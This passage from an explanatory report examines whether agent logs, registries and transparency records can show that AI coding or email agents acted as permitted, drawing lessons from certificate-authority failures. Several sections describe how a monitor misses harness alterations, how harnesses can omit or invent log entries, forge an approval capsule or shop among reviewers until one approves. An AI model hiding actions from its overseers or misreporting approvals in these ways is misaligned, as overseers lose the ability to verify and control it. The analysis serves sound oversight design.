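Even with exit codes, the monitor can miss an alteration to the last tool output of a run. The harness may never send that output back to the model, so the proxy has no text to compare with the version in the record. One of the two alterations missed in the main GPT-5.5 test was of this kind.

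Above all, anyone relying on the ledger has to trust whoever runs it. In the study, the harness could not write to the ledger, and network controls kept it from bypassing the proxy. But the operator owned the database and could have rewritten it. The release manager may accept this, since they work for the operator and mainly want protection from a faulty agent or harness. A customer or regulator has more reason to worry, because the operator whose conduct is in question could have changed both records.

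The company that hosts the model can provide a copy of the model calls that is beyond the operator's control. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. Even a full set would contain only the messages, so it could confirm that the harness sent the model a message reporting that the tests had passed, but not that they had passed. The provider may also sell the agent, in which case it is not disinterested.

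### Two histories, one log

The experiments show that readers often fail to spot a gap in a record. Zhao proves that no reader can spot certain gaps from the log alone.

The proof starts with a claim about every action of some kind, such as "a person approved every external email". A rule uses certain records to judge the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. A sound rule returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false. The proof assumes that the agent's side may leave actions out of its records but does not invent any. It also assumes that independent writers accurately record what passes through them, and that the agent's side cannot alter their records.

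Now take two possible histories, w₁ and w₂, that leave the same records:

R(w₁) = R(w₂), with the claim true in w₁ and false in w₂

The rule's only input is R, so it must return the same verdict for w₁ and w₂. "Supported" would be wrong for w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong for w₁, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". This is the same-records lemma, and the main results follow from it.

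Suppose an auditor has only the agent's log, which lists twenty emails, all properly approved. Those may be the only emails the agent sent, or it may have sent a twenty-first without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so no sound rule can return "supported" for the claim that every email was approved. The same argument applies to any log the agent's side could write, however long or detailed, because an unrecorded violation is always possible. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by someone else don't help, since the missing email changes neither the entries nor anything computed from them. These devices establish the log's integrity, but supporting the claim also requires evidence that the log is complete.

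The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the agent's side recorded that a person approved an email, the same records could exist even if nobody approved it. The auditor needs an independent record of the approval that covers the details that matter, such as the recipient.

Refuting the claim is much easier, because a claim about every email is false if one email breaks the rule. Suppose the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete log of permissions, kept by an independent server, contains none that covers it. In every history compatible with those records, the agent sent the email without permission, so "contradicted" is correct even if all the other records for the month are missing.

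Harnesses can also invent entries, as the altered version of aider did, but Zhao's model assumes they cannot. Without that assumption, a self-written log is even weaker evidence, because more histories could lie behind the same records. The auditor would then also need independent evidence that the offending email was sent.

None of this makes a self-written log worthless. "Undecidable" means that the records don't settle the matter, and people often act on less than proof. Let v be the chance that a violation occurred, before anyone looks at the log, and let m be the chance that the log would omit it. If the log shows no violation, the chance that one occurred is:

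P = v·m / (v·m + 1 − v)

Suppose v is 10%. If the harness loses entries only by accident, and m is 9% (the share of tool calls missing from SWE-agent's GPT-5.5 records), a clean log cuts the chance of a violation to about 1%. If the harness omits every violation, m is 100% and the chance stays at 10%, so a clean log provides no evidence. Nobody can tell from the log which case applies. An operator could estimate accidental losses by running a second writer on a sample of runs, but that estimate would be of little use if the harness omits entries selectively.

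### When a confirmation is not an authorization

Zhao's email case applies these results to records from several writers. The firm's statement that a person approves every external email is too vague to check, so Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a grant for each of these emails, a permission from the authorization server that specifies the recipient and the hash of the attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count.

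The auditor has three logs. The agent writes the first, which has signatures and a hash chain. The authorization server writes the second, and the firm's identity team exports it. The third comes from the mail gateway, a server that handles every external email and computes each attachment's hash itself. The auditor also has the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows email to any domain. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but not what it sent in March.

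The records match for an email on 4 March. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment hash. That email met the policy, but proving the claim about March still requires a matching approval for every other delivery.

The email sent to the press address on 6 March breaks the policy because the server's log has no grant for it. That log is complete for the relevant period and the gateway recorded the delivery, so this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

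The agent's own interface wrote the record of the confirmation in the chat window, so that record is evidence only that the interface logged a click under somebody's account. The policy requires permission for this recipient and this attachment from a system that the agent does not control. Under a draft IETF standard that Zhao cites, confirmations of this kind "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Companies have long applied the same principle to payments, where one person approves, another pays, and a separate system records the approval. For the coding agent, a click on "approve" in its chat window is only a confirmation, and permission would come from the company's review system and specify the build.

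A firm might have people confirm each action separately, but they may then start approving without looking. P-7 instead allows one grant to list several documents for the same recipient, so that a person can approve a batch with some care. The grant still cannot show what the person understood.

For another email, the agent's log lists no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because a grant may have been recorded in the lost log. This is fair to the firm, but it also means that losing a log can prevent an adverse verdict, so Zhao reports the loss as a separate failure. A release gate can be stricter because it runs before deployment. If the approvals for the coding agent's build are missing, the gate can block the deployment until somebody finds them or approves the build again.

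The last discrepancy shows that passing integrity checks doesn't prove a log is complete. The agent's log passes every signature and hash check and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which unless the gateway also records which program sent each email.

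The gateway would be more useful if it checked for a grant before delivering anything. It would then have stopped the press email, which the logs could only reveal after it was sent. Zhao also advises second writers to keep only the details that the rule needs, because their records raise privacy problems of their own. A mail gateway can do this fairly easily, but a proxy that copies every message to and from a model keeps far more.

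### What European law requires of a log

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

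Article 12 does not specify who should write the log, whether anyone else should keep a second one, or how an auditor could tell that entries are missing. It also does not require a record linking each approval to a particular action. A log that only the harness writes could apparently satisfy Article 12, even though it could not prove a claim such as "a person approved every deployment". Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

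The duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Whether they cover an agent depends on its use, and one that patches an ordinary web service may never fall under them. High-risk systems already on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Developers revise agents often, so an agent may not keep the exemption for long.

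## What did the failures of certificate authorities show?

Records the agent doesn't control help only if the relying party can trust whoever keeps them. The web has depended on outside attesters since the 1990s, and their failures are unusually well documented because browser makers investigate them publicly.

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser receives a public key and must check whether it belongs to the bank or to someone intercepting the connection. A certificate authority is an organization that signs certificates linking public keys to websites. Before signing, it normally asks the applicant to prove control of the site's domain, for example by publishing a random string on the site or in the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to find websites.

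Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Chrome accepts a certificate if a recognised authority issued it, and may otherwise show a warning. Other browsers and operating systems also ship with lists of authorities, which few users have ever looked at. The browser is the relying party, the authority is the attester, and the list contains the trust anchors.

### Any authority can vouch for any website

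A bank may choose its authority with great care, but browsers will equally accept a certificate for the bank's domain from any other authority on the list. Suppose there are n authorities and each has a probability p of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 100 authorities and p = 0.5%, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a list of fairly reliable authorities can still be unsafe as a whole. If the bank could make browsers accept only one named authority, the risk would fall to 0.5%.

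Adding authorities makes the web less safe, whereas adding checkers makes a release gate stricter if all of them must approve. The two independent checkers in the earlier calculation let through 4 out of 100 false justifications when both had to approve, but would let through 36 if one approval were enough. A company that lets its coding agent try reviewers until one approves has the same weakness as the web.

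### Four failures

| Authority | Who raised the alarm | Audits | From the alarm to distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar (2011) | A Gmail user in Iran | Held a current audit certificate | 6 days |
| WoSign and StartCom (2016) | GitHub | Auditor missed the problems, according to Mozilla | 9 weeks, for new certificates |
| Symantec (2015–2018) | A posting on a public mailing list | Auditors reported some problems, but browsers did not act on them | 21 months |
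| Entrust (2024) | A member of Google's Chrome team | Subject to yearly audits | 8 months, for new certificates |

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that served ordinary websites and the Dutch government. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed a break-in at the company for the security firm Fox-IT in *Black Tulip*. An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered false certificates on 19 July, after repairing a routine test that compared issued certificates with its administrative records. It revoked those it found but missed one that covered Google's sites, including Gmail.

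DigiNotar had evidence by 28 July that computers in Iran were checking the false certificates, according to Fox-IT's *Interim Report*. The public heard nothing until 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a browser warning on a Google support forum. Chrome showed the warning because it had an extra check for Google's own certificates. Attackers had been using the false Google certificate for weeks to intercept connections from roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, and may have obtained their passwords.

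DigiNotar generally kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder tampered with the logs. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that a lack of suspicious entries proved nothing. Zhao reaches the same conclusion about logs written only by the agent's side. Hoogstraaten's team identified 531 false certificates but couldn't show that there were no others, so browser makers had to reject everything DigiNotar had signed.

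Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked whether Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, would keep accepting audits from PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had vouched for DigiNotar's controls. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar's latest audit certificate was dated 1 November 2010, less than eight months before the break-in. Others in the discussion suggested that the auditor had done a bad job, that DigiNotar had hidden something, or that a company could pass a proper audit despite serious weaknesses. They couldn't tell which, because the public audit statement was only about a page long.

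DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month of the public warning, but its failure also affected people outside the company. The Dutch state took over its management and, according to SCL's *The DigiNotar Case*, arranged for Microsoft to delay blocking DigiNotar's certificates so that public services had time to replace them. In the meantime, citizens continued to use connections that attackers might have compromised.

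WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, broke the rules deliberately. Whalley (2016), in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, writes that GitHub, the code-hosting company, told Google on 17 August 2016 that WoSign had issued a certificate for a GitHub domain without permission. The investigation that followed found that WoSign had also backdated certificates to December 2015 to evade a ban on new certificates using SHA-1, an outdated hash function. The ban took effect on 1 January 2016.

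Mozilla exposed the backdating by comparing those dates with timestamps from public transparency logs in the same certificates. The timestamps were later than the ban. WoSign could choose the date on a certificate but not the log's timestamp, so the log provided evidence that WoSign had not written. WoSign first denied the backdating and later admitted to 64 cases, according to the PKI Consortium (2016). It had also bought StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority, without telling browser makers, and Whalley says the management of both companies tried to mislead browser makers about the purchase.

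The Register (2016) reported that Mozilla also criticized WoSign's auditor, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young. Mozilla then stopped accepting that office's audits. Chrome rejected certificates that either authority issued after 21 October 2016 and gradually stopped trusting older ones. The two authorities' customers had to find another authority, and Google warned that some sites could stop working in the first affected version of Chrome.

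Symantec's main failure was poor supervision. In 2015, it emerged that its staff had issued test certificates for domains belonging to other companies, including Google. On 19 January 2017, a post on Mozilla's public mailing list reported more improper certificates. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says that Symantec had let outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* says that CrossCert, a Korean partner, issued 127 certificates that investigators confirmed as improper. CrossCert's employees issued some of these by overriding warnings in Symantec's system, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

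Symantec supervised its partners mainly through their audits. But CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money, another partner had the wrong type of audit, and a third had used an unlicensed auditor. Symantec said that its own auditor, KPMG, focused on whether the partners' audit reports had arrived, what they concluded and how Symantec planned to fix any problems. Several layers of checking therefore relied on the same inadequate reports. When Symantec later reviewed certificates issued by partners other than CrossCert, it judged the certificates by the partners' own logs.

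The auditors had caught some of the problems. Symantec's 2015 audits reported the test certificates, employees with unauthorised access, and a failure to review logs, but Mozilla raised no objection at the time. Browser makers later agreed on a slow timetable so that websites could switch authorities. Chrome withdrew trust in stages, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes, and finished in October 2018. Website owners had to replace their certificates, in some cases twice, while Symantec sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert.

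Entrust's case began with a much smaller fault. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*, about 26,668 certificates lacked a required link to Entrust's published practices. Ryan Dickson of Google's Chrome team pointed this out in 2024. At first, Entrust kept issuing the faulty certificates and did not revoke the existing ones. It argued that the missing link had no effect on security and that replacing the certificates would burden customers. The rules required revocation within five days, but by 1 May Entrust had revoked only 55% of them.

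Entrust may have been right that the missing link endangered nobody, but browser makers also had to judge how the company would behave after a dangerous mistake. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve, and announced that Chrome would by default reject Entrust certificates issued from 12 November 2024. Chrome used the transparency logs' timestamps to apply the cut-off, so Entrust could not have avoided it by backdating certificates. *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024) expressed Entrust's disappointment and promised improvement, but Entrust's customers still had to switch to another authority.

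Google later took similar action against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, announced on 30 May 2025 according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* gives the cut-off for new certificates as 31 July.

### Why users could not withdraw trust

Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days but continued to trust some Symantec certificates for almost two years. Size probably explains much of the difference, because rejecting an authority breaks every website that uses its certificates, which makes the largest authorities the hardest to punish.

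In 2011, after an intruder obtained false certificates through Comodo, then one of the largest certificate authorities, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike argued that users had no practical way to withdraw their trust from an authority. He estimated that Comodo had certified between a fifth and a quarter of secure websites, too many for browser makers to cut off. Users could delete Comodo from their own lists of trusted authorities, but they would then get warnings on all those sites. Website owners chose which authorities certified their sites, and browser makers chose which authorities to trust, but users bore much of the risk.

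Marlinspike's alternative was Convergence, an add-on for Firefox. It replaced authorities with notaries, servers elsewhere on the internet that fetched a site's certificate over their own connections. The browser could check whether a notary had received the same certificate as the user. An attacker who controlled a network in Iran could not easily fool a notary in Germany. Users chose their own notaries and could replace one without losing access to any website.

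Convergence let users choose which notaries to trust, but it did not spread. Adam Langley of Google explained in 2011 that almost no Chrome users would change the default notaries, so in practice Google would have to run them. Google would then receive information about which sites people visited, and a notary outage could stop the browser from working. Notaries also could not reach a company's internal websites, and they could raise false alarms about sites that used several certificates at once.

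### Making false certificates visible

Engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, which helps people find false certificates after an authority has issued them. Authorities normally submit each certificate to public logs before issuing it. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, promising to add the certificate to the log within about a day. The major browsers now reject a public authority's certificate if it lacks these timestamps.

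The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree. The software hashes every certificate, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash remains, called the root. Take a log with eight certificates whose hashes are h₁ to h₈, and let H be the hash function:

a = H(h₁, h₂), b = H(h₃, h₄), c = H(h₅, h₆), d = H(h₇, h₈)

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

The operator signs and publishes the root, and anyone can save it as a checkpoint.

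Suppose a website owner wants to confirm that the third certificate is in the log. The operator supplies h₄, a and H(c, d). The owner hashes the certificate to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get b, combines a with b, and then combines the result with H(c, d). If the final hash matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. This inclusion proof takes three hashes for eight certificates. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. A simple hash chain could require a hash for every later entry.

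A consistency proof shows that old entries have not changed. Suppose somebody saved the root, H(a, b), when the log contained only the first four certificates. When the log has grown to eight, the operator supplies H(c, d), and the checker hashes it together with the saved root and compares the result with the new root. The two will not match if the operator has altered or removed any of the first four certificates.

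These proofs show that a certificate is in the log and that nobody has rewritten the log, but not that the certificate is genuine. A log operator could also show different logs to different people, so the people who monitor logs need to compare the signed roots they receive. Browsers usually check only the signed timestamps and leave the other checks to someone else.

### Limiting what an authority can do

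Domain owners can also publish a CAA record in DNS that names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for them. Every authority has had to check these records since 2017. In the weakest-link calculation, a rule like this would cut the risk from 39% to 0.5% if nobody could get round it. But browsers do not check the record, so an intruder who controls an authority can ignore it. The record therefore protects better against an honest authority's mistakes than against a break-in like DigiNotar's.

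Since September 2025, authorities have also had to check from several places on the internet that an applicant controls a domain, and refuse the certificate if too many of the results disagree. An attacker who diverts traffic near one of those places will probably not fool the others. This is close to Marlinspike's idea, except that authorities consult the distant servers and users do not have to choose them.

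The industry has also shortened the life of certificates. In March 2026, the maximum fell from 398 days to 200, and it will fall to 100 days in 2027 and 47 in 2029. This limits the damage from a false certificate, because even software that never checks for revocation will reject it once it expires. It also pushes website owners to automate replacement, which should make it easier to stop trusting a large authority.

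### How the repairs worked in practice

In autumn 2026, attackers hijacked the registries for .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa) domains. They obtained 12 certificates for Google and YouTube domains, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026). CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports 32 certificates in all, found through transparency logs.

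The authorities may have followed their procedures correctly and still got the wrong answer, because the attackers controlled the directory those procedures relied on. Checking from several places gives little protection against this, since the false records can look the same from everywhere. The attackers could in principle have changed the CAA records too.

The logs still helped limit the damage. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) says that Chrome blocked the certificates and Google used the logs to find and block others issued for different organisations. It advises domain owners to monitor the logs for all their domains and to publish restrictive CAA records.

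On 17 October 2026, a researcher reported a different kind of failure at the Indian authority eMudhra. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that eMudhra had generated eight signing keys with too little randomness, which let anyone forge a certificate for any website. The researcher proved this by signing a message with all eight keys. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) says attackers could have recovered the keys any time since April 2025. Chrome and Firefox blocked the affected certificates on the day of the report, but some other software needed updates.

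The logs contained no certificates signed with these keys during those 18 months. This is good evidence that nobody had used them to attack users of the major browsers, which reject unlogged certificates. DigiNotar's clean logs had provided no such evidence, because an intruder could issue a certificate and then delete its entry. But many other programs accept unlogged certificates, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against them. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public record of the case, still listed it as open on 10 November.

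A public log can also go unread. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. Chrome and Firefox did not trust Fina, but Microsoft did. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare missed them until other people reported them in September 2025, even though it offers its customers alerts about new certificates.

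### What carries over to agents

Designers of agent registries have borrowed certificates and transparency logs, but an agent's justification is harder to check than a certificate. A certificate contains one narrow claim, that a key belongs to a domain. The domain's owner knows whether this is true, can check it again at any time, and has a strong reason to object if it is false. The coding agent's request contains several claims about one event, and often nobody has both the knowledge and the motive to check them.

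The approvals are the closest match. If a log entry names two people as approvers of a build, they know whether they approved it, and the company can notify them whenever their names appear. No such person exists for the tests or the scan. Somebody could run both again on the same build, but that costs money, and the result may differ if the live system or the scanner's list of vulnerabilities has changed. If the harness left out a failed run, perhaps nobody outside it knows the run took place.

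A public log can raise q, the chance in Tirole's inequality that a hidden fault is discovered, but only if someone who can recognise the fault reads the entry. If such a person checks 10% of entries and spots 80% of the false ones they check, the log will expose 8% of false entries. Asking the named approvers to confirm each entry might raise that figure, but stronger cryptographic proofs would not.

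The browsers' rule of rejecting unlogged certificates is easier to apply to agents. A release gate can refuse any deployment unless its justification is already in a log that the agent can't alter. The log will then contain a justification for every deployment that passes the gate, but it may still omit failed test runs that the agent didn't submit.

Certificates are also safe to publish, while a justification may reveal customer data or a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed. The company could publish only a hash, but then outsiders could not notice a false approval in the justification.

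Even a closely monitored log usually reveals a problem only after it has happened. This still helps with a bad certificate, because browsers can block it before an attacker uses it again. A deployment can sometimes be reversed too, but a payment may be gone by the time the account holder sees it, and a patient may already have taken the wrong drug. For actions that may be irreversible, the relying party needs someone to confirm the facts before the agent acts.

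Browser makers can also ruin a certificate authority by no longer trusting it, as happened to DigiNotar, because a few of them decide which authorities billions of users rely on. But if a single company stops trusting an outside service that vouches for agents, the service loses only that customer, and other companies may never hear why.

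## What does an entry in an agent registry prove?

An agent registry lists agents, usually with each one's name, owner, public key and current status. A release manager has more reason to believe a registered agent's request than a stranger's, but mainly about who is making the request.

### Who keeps the list

The simplest registry is one the operator keeps. The coding agent's entry might name the team responsible for it, the code it is allowed to change and the services it is allowed to deploy to.

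A platform vendor that hosts agents for many companies can keep the list instead. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes a platform that gives each agent an identifier it never reassigns. The platform also signs a grant, which the agent exchanges for access to another company's service. That company decides once to trust the platform's published keys, then relies on the platform to identify each agent.

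The Agent Name Service (ANS) is one proposal for a shared registry of agents from many operators and platforms. A related project, DNS-AID, has no central registry. The Linux Foundation (2026) describes it as a way for operators to publish their agents' details in DNS, where other software can look them up.

### The case for the operator

There is a strong case for having the operator keep the registry itself. The operator chose the model, wrote the instructions and set the permissions, whereas an outside registrar mostly knows what the operator submits. The operator can also link each entry to a named employee and to the server that issues permissions, so people can find out who owns the agent when something breaks.

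An operator can stop a coding agent's deployments immediately by disabling the agent's credential at its own release gate. Outsiders usually find out later, because many of them save an agent's status and refresh it only occasionally. If a payment agent makes 30 payments an hour and a bank refreshes its status every two hours, the bank could accept up to 60 payments after the operator has withdrawn the agent.

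This may be all the identification the release manager needs for the coding agent's request, since the manager works for the operator and only wants to know that the request came from the right agent. A customer or another company, however, would have to take the operator's word for the whole entry.

### Registering one agent

*Agent Name Service* began as a proposal for a universal directory of agents, which *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) set out along with an analysis of the threats to it. The second version, by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, ties each agent to a domain name and adds a transparency log. Suppose the company registers its coding agent as ans://v1.0.0.deploy.example.com. The steps, which GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* lists for that company's own service, are these:

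1. The company sends the agent's details and its requests for certificates to a registration authority, the outside party that handles registrations.
2. The registration authority checks that the company controls the domain, normally with the same DNS test that web certificate authorities use.
3. The company receives two certificates. A public certificate authority issues the first, which covers the domain, as it would for a website. A private one issues the second, which links a key to the agent's full name, including the version number.
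4. The company publishes DNS records that let others find the agent and check its certificates.
5. The registration authority enters the registration in the transparency log, and the agent becomes active. The company can attach the log's receipt, a signed proof that the entry is there, to a file describing the agent.

Another company's software can then choose how much to check. The IETF page for the draft lists three levels. Bronze relies on the certificates alone. Silver also compares them with fingerprints published in DNS, and Gold adds a check of the transparency log.

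A new version of the agent needs a new name. According to GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale*, even a minor version change leads the registry to revoke the old identity certificate and log the change. In the coding agent's request, this helps keep approvals for Monday's build from being attached to Tuesday's. However, a certificate only shows who holds a key, and the operator could change the software that uses the key without registering a new version.

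### What the relying party learns

| Question about the coding agent | What a valid registration shows |
|---|---|
| What is it called? | A name under a domain that the company controlled at registration |
| Is this the agent with that name? | It can use the secret key that belongs to the name |
| Is the registration current? | Yes, as of the last time the relying party checked |
| Is it running the registered version? | Not established by the certificate |
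| May it deploy this build? | Not established |
| Did the tests pass, and did two people approve? | Not established |

Bayes' rule makes the limit precise. Let F mean that a justification is false, T that it is true, and V that the agent's registration is valid:

P(F | V) / P(T | V) = [P(F) / P(T)] × [P(V | F) / P(V | T)]

If every agent that asks to deploy has a valid registration, V has probability 1 whether the justification is true or false. The last ratio is then 1, and the check does not change the odds. In the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000 justifications, 100 were false. If 30 of those come from impostors without a registered key, rejecting them leaves 70 false justifications among 970, a useful reduction from 10% to 7.2%. But the other 70 come from genuine agents with valid registrations, and a better registry would not catch any of them.

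*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) similarly argues that we learn very little about whether to let software proceed from knowing which software is asking. It may also be unclear what the name refers to. Flanagan, a digital-identity consultant, attended the IETF's November 2026 meeting, where participants discussed the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. An agent that creates a helper agent complicates this further. Flanagan also worries that identifiers meant to build trust in agents could let services connect one person's activities across the web.

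### What the proponents sell

*Verifiable identity for AI agents*, from the Agent Name Service (ANS) project, states that applications still have to decide what another agent may do. Jared Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, goes further in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (2026). He writes that ANS would let agents confirm what other agents have authority to do, and would let businesses detect a change of software or ownership.

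In Sine's example, a supplier buys a purchasing agent, keeps its software and domain name the same, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's products. If the supplier also keeps the agent's keys, every check in the registration steps above still succeeds. The registry would need another source, such as a company register, to learn of the sale.

GoDaddy, which employs Courtney, sells domain names, and every ANS registration needs one. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* describes its own implementation of ANS and its searchable registry. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced plans in June to launch ANS as an open standard, which should make it harder for one company to control the specification but doesn't remove GoDaddy's commercial interest. Infoblox, which first developed DNS-AID, sells DNS services. In a joint statement with GoDaddy, Infoblox argues that trust decisions should rest on open,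 checkable signals and not on a vendor's private reputation scores. This position is sensible, but it also suits both companies because their products supply such signals.

### Registering actions as well as agents

An agent registry doesn't record what agents do. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) proposes a record, called a capsule, for each action. SCITT is an IETF framework for entering signed statements in a transparency log. A capsule contains a verdict (such as executed, blocked, denied or timed out), a disposition, which covers the decision and whether a person, a policy or an outside party made it, and a description of the action's effect.

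Two of Mih's rules address weaknesses in ordinary logs. The software must write a capsule for every verdict, including refusals, because a log of successes alone can't show that a gate ever stopped anything. The capsule must also distinguish an action that the software only sent from one whose result it observed. For the coding agent, "deployment requested" and "deployment completed" would be different states, and another field would show whether the gate observed the deployment directly or relied on another program's report.

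Mih also claims, too strongly, that the format guarantees some kinds of honesty. The table compares what a capsule might contain with what the format's basic checks can enforce.

| The capsule's content | What the basic checks can enforce |
|---|---|
| A person made the decision | The field for "a person acted" does not contradict the field for "who approved" |
| Somebody observed the result of the deployment | The capsule includes a hash, in the right form, of some response |
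| The other party signed a statement about the result | The capsule includes a reference to such a statement, in the right form |

The format rules out a capsule that says a policy approved the action but a person acted, though a capsule can still name a person as approver when nobody approved anything. A program can also invent a response and hash it. Catching this requires the response itself and somebody who knows whether it is genuine. The check on the other party's statement doesn't cover its signature, which Mih leaves to a separate step.

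### Anchoring a false capsule

Suppose that on Tuesday a faulty harness records that a person approved the coding agent's new build, although nobody did. It writes a capsule with "human" as the approver and computes the capsule's identifier:

ID = SHA-256(capsule without its ID)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The harness signs the identifier with its key. A registrar, which may be a separate party, puts the same identifier in its own signed statement and submits that to a transparency service. The service logs the statement and returns a receipt, and the capsule is then "anchored".

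Every check succeeds, so an auditor can conclude that whoever held the harness's key signed this capsule, that a particular registrar submitted it, and that it existed by the time the log accepted it. The auditor still has no evidence that anyone approved the build. As Mih points out, the signature also does not show that the key's holder had authority to speak for the operator. An ANS certificate could help establish that authority by connecting the key to a domain.

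The harness chooses the timestamp inside the capsule, so it could write a capsule on Thursday, date it Tuesday and then register it. WoSign backdated certificates in much the same way, and the log's own timestamps exposed the backdating. Mih nevertheless uses the capsule's timestamp to work out when a postponed decision expires. This lets everyone compute the same expiry time, but a harness that dates the postponement later than it happened can keep the decision open longer.

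Anchoring a false capsule can still be useful to an auditor. If the fix takes down the service on Wednesday, the harness cannot replace the account it recorded on Tuesday with a more convenient one. The auditor can compare the capsule with the authorization server's log and show that the harness recorded an approval that does not appear there. In terms of Tirole's inequality, anchoring makes a lie more likely to be detected, provided that somebody has a second record and compares the two.

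*Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026) builds a larger scheme around records of this kind. It divides accountability into four questions: whether the agent had permission, which person authorised this exact action, what the agent did, and whether the surrounding software enforced the rules. Each question can have its own record, and a shared hash of the action or an explicit signed cross-reference links the records. The scheme has two tiers: self-attested records, and anchored records, which also have an entry in a transparency service.

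Mih and colleagues acknowledge that registration proves that a signed claim existed at a certain time, not that the claim is true. It also can't guarantee that the operator registered every action, or that no contradictory record exists elsewhere. Their name for the anchored tier, the "disinterested tier", is misleading because, although the log's keeper may be disinterested, the false capsule still comes from the same harness. Three of the five people who wrote the draft work for companies in this business or a related one, including Mih's Action State Group and Schrock's EMILIA Protocol.

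### Permission to act

A third line of work deals with permissions. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. Its framework, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), combines WIMSE, an architecture for identifying running software, with OAuth 2.0, a widely used family of standards for granting limited access. Kasselman and colleagues work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell identity products.

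Under such a framework, the coding agent would prove which piece of software it is and receive a token, which is a temporary credential for a particular service. The token would show that an authorization server allowed the access. It would show that two people had approved this build only if the server required their approval before issuing the token.

### How far the standards have got

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and an individual draft has no official standing. When a working group adopts a draft, it has agreed to develop the text but has not necessarily approved it.

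| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| ANS v2 (Courtney and colleagues) | Individual draft from April 2026, with an expiry date of 15 October 2026 |
| Action capsules (Mih) | Individual draft from August 2026, expiring on 1 March 2027 |
| Composition of records (Mih and colleagues) | Individual draft from August 2026, expiring on 17 February 2027 |
| AIMS (Kasselman and colleagues) | Adopted by the WIMSE working group, which replaced it with its own draft by September 2026 |

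AIMS is therefore the furthest along. The IETF has been much less sure what to do about the rest. At its July 2026 meeting, participants favoured a working group on agent protocols by 154 to 51 but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38, according to Forkast. One participant suggested that what others saw as fragmentation might be early experimentation, according to the IETF's minutes (2026).

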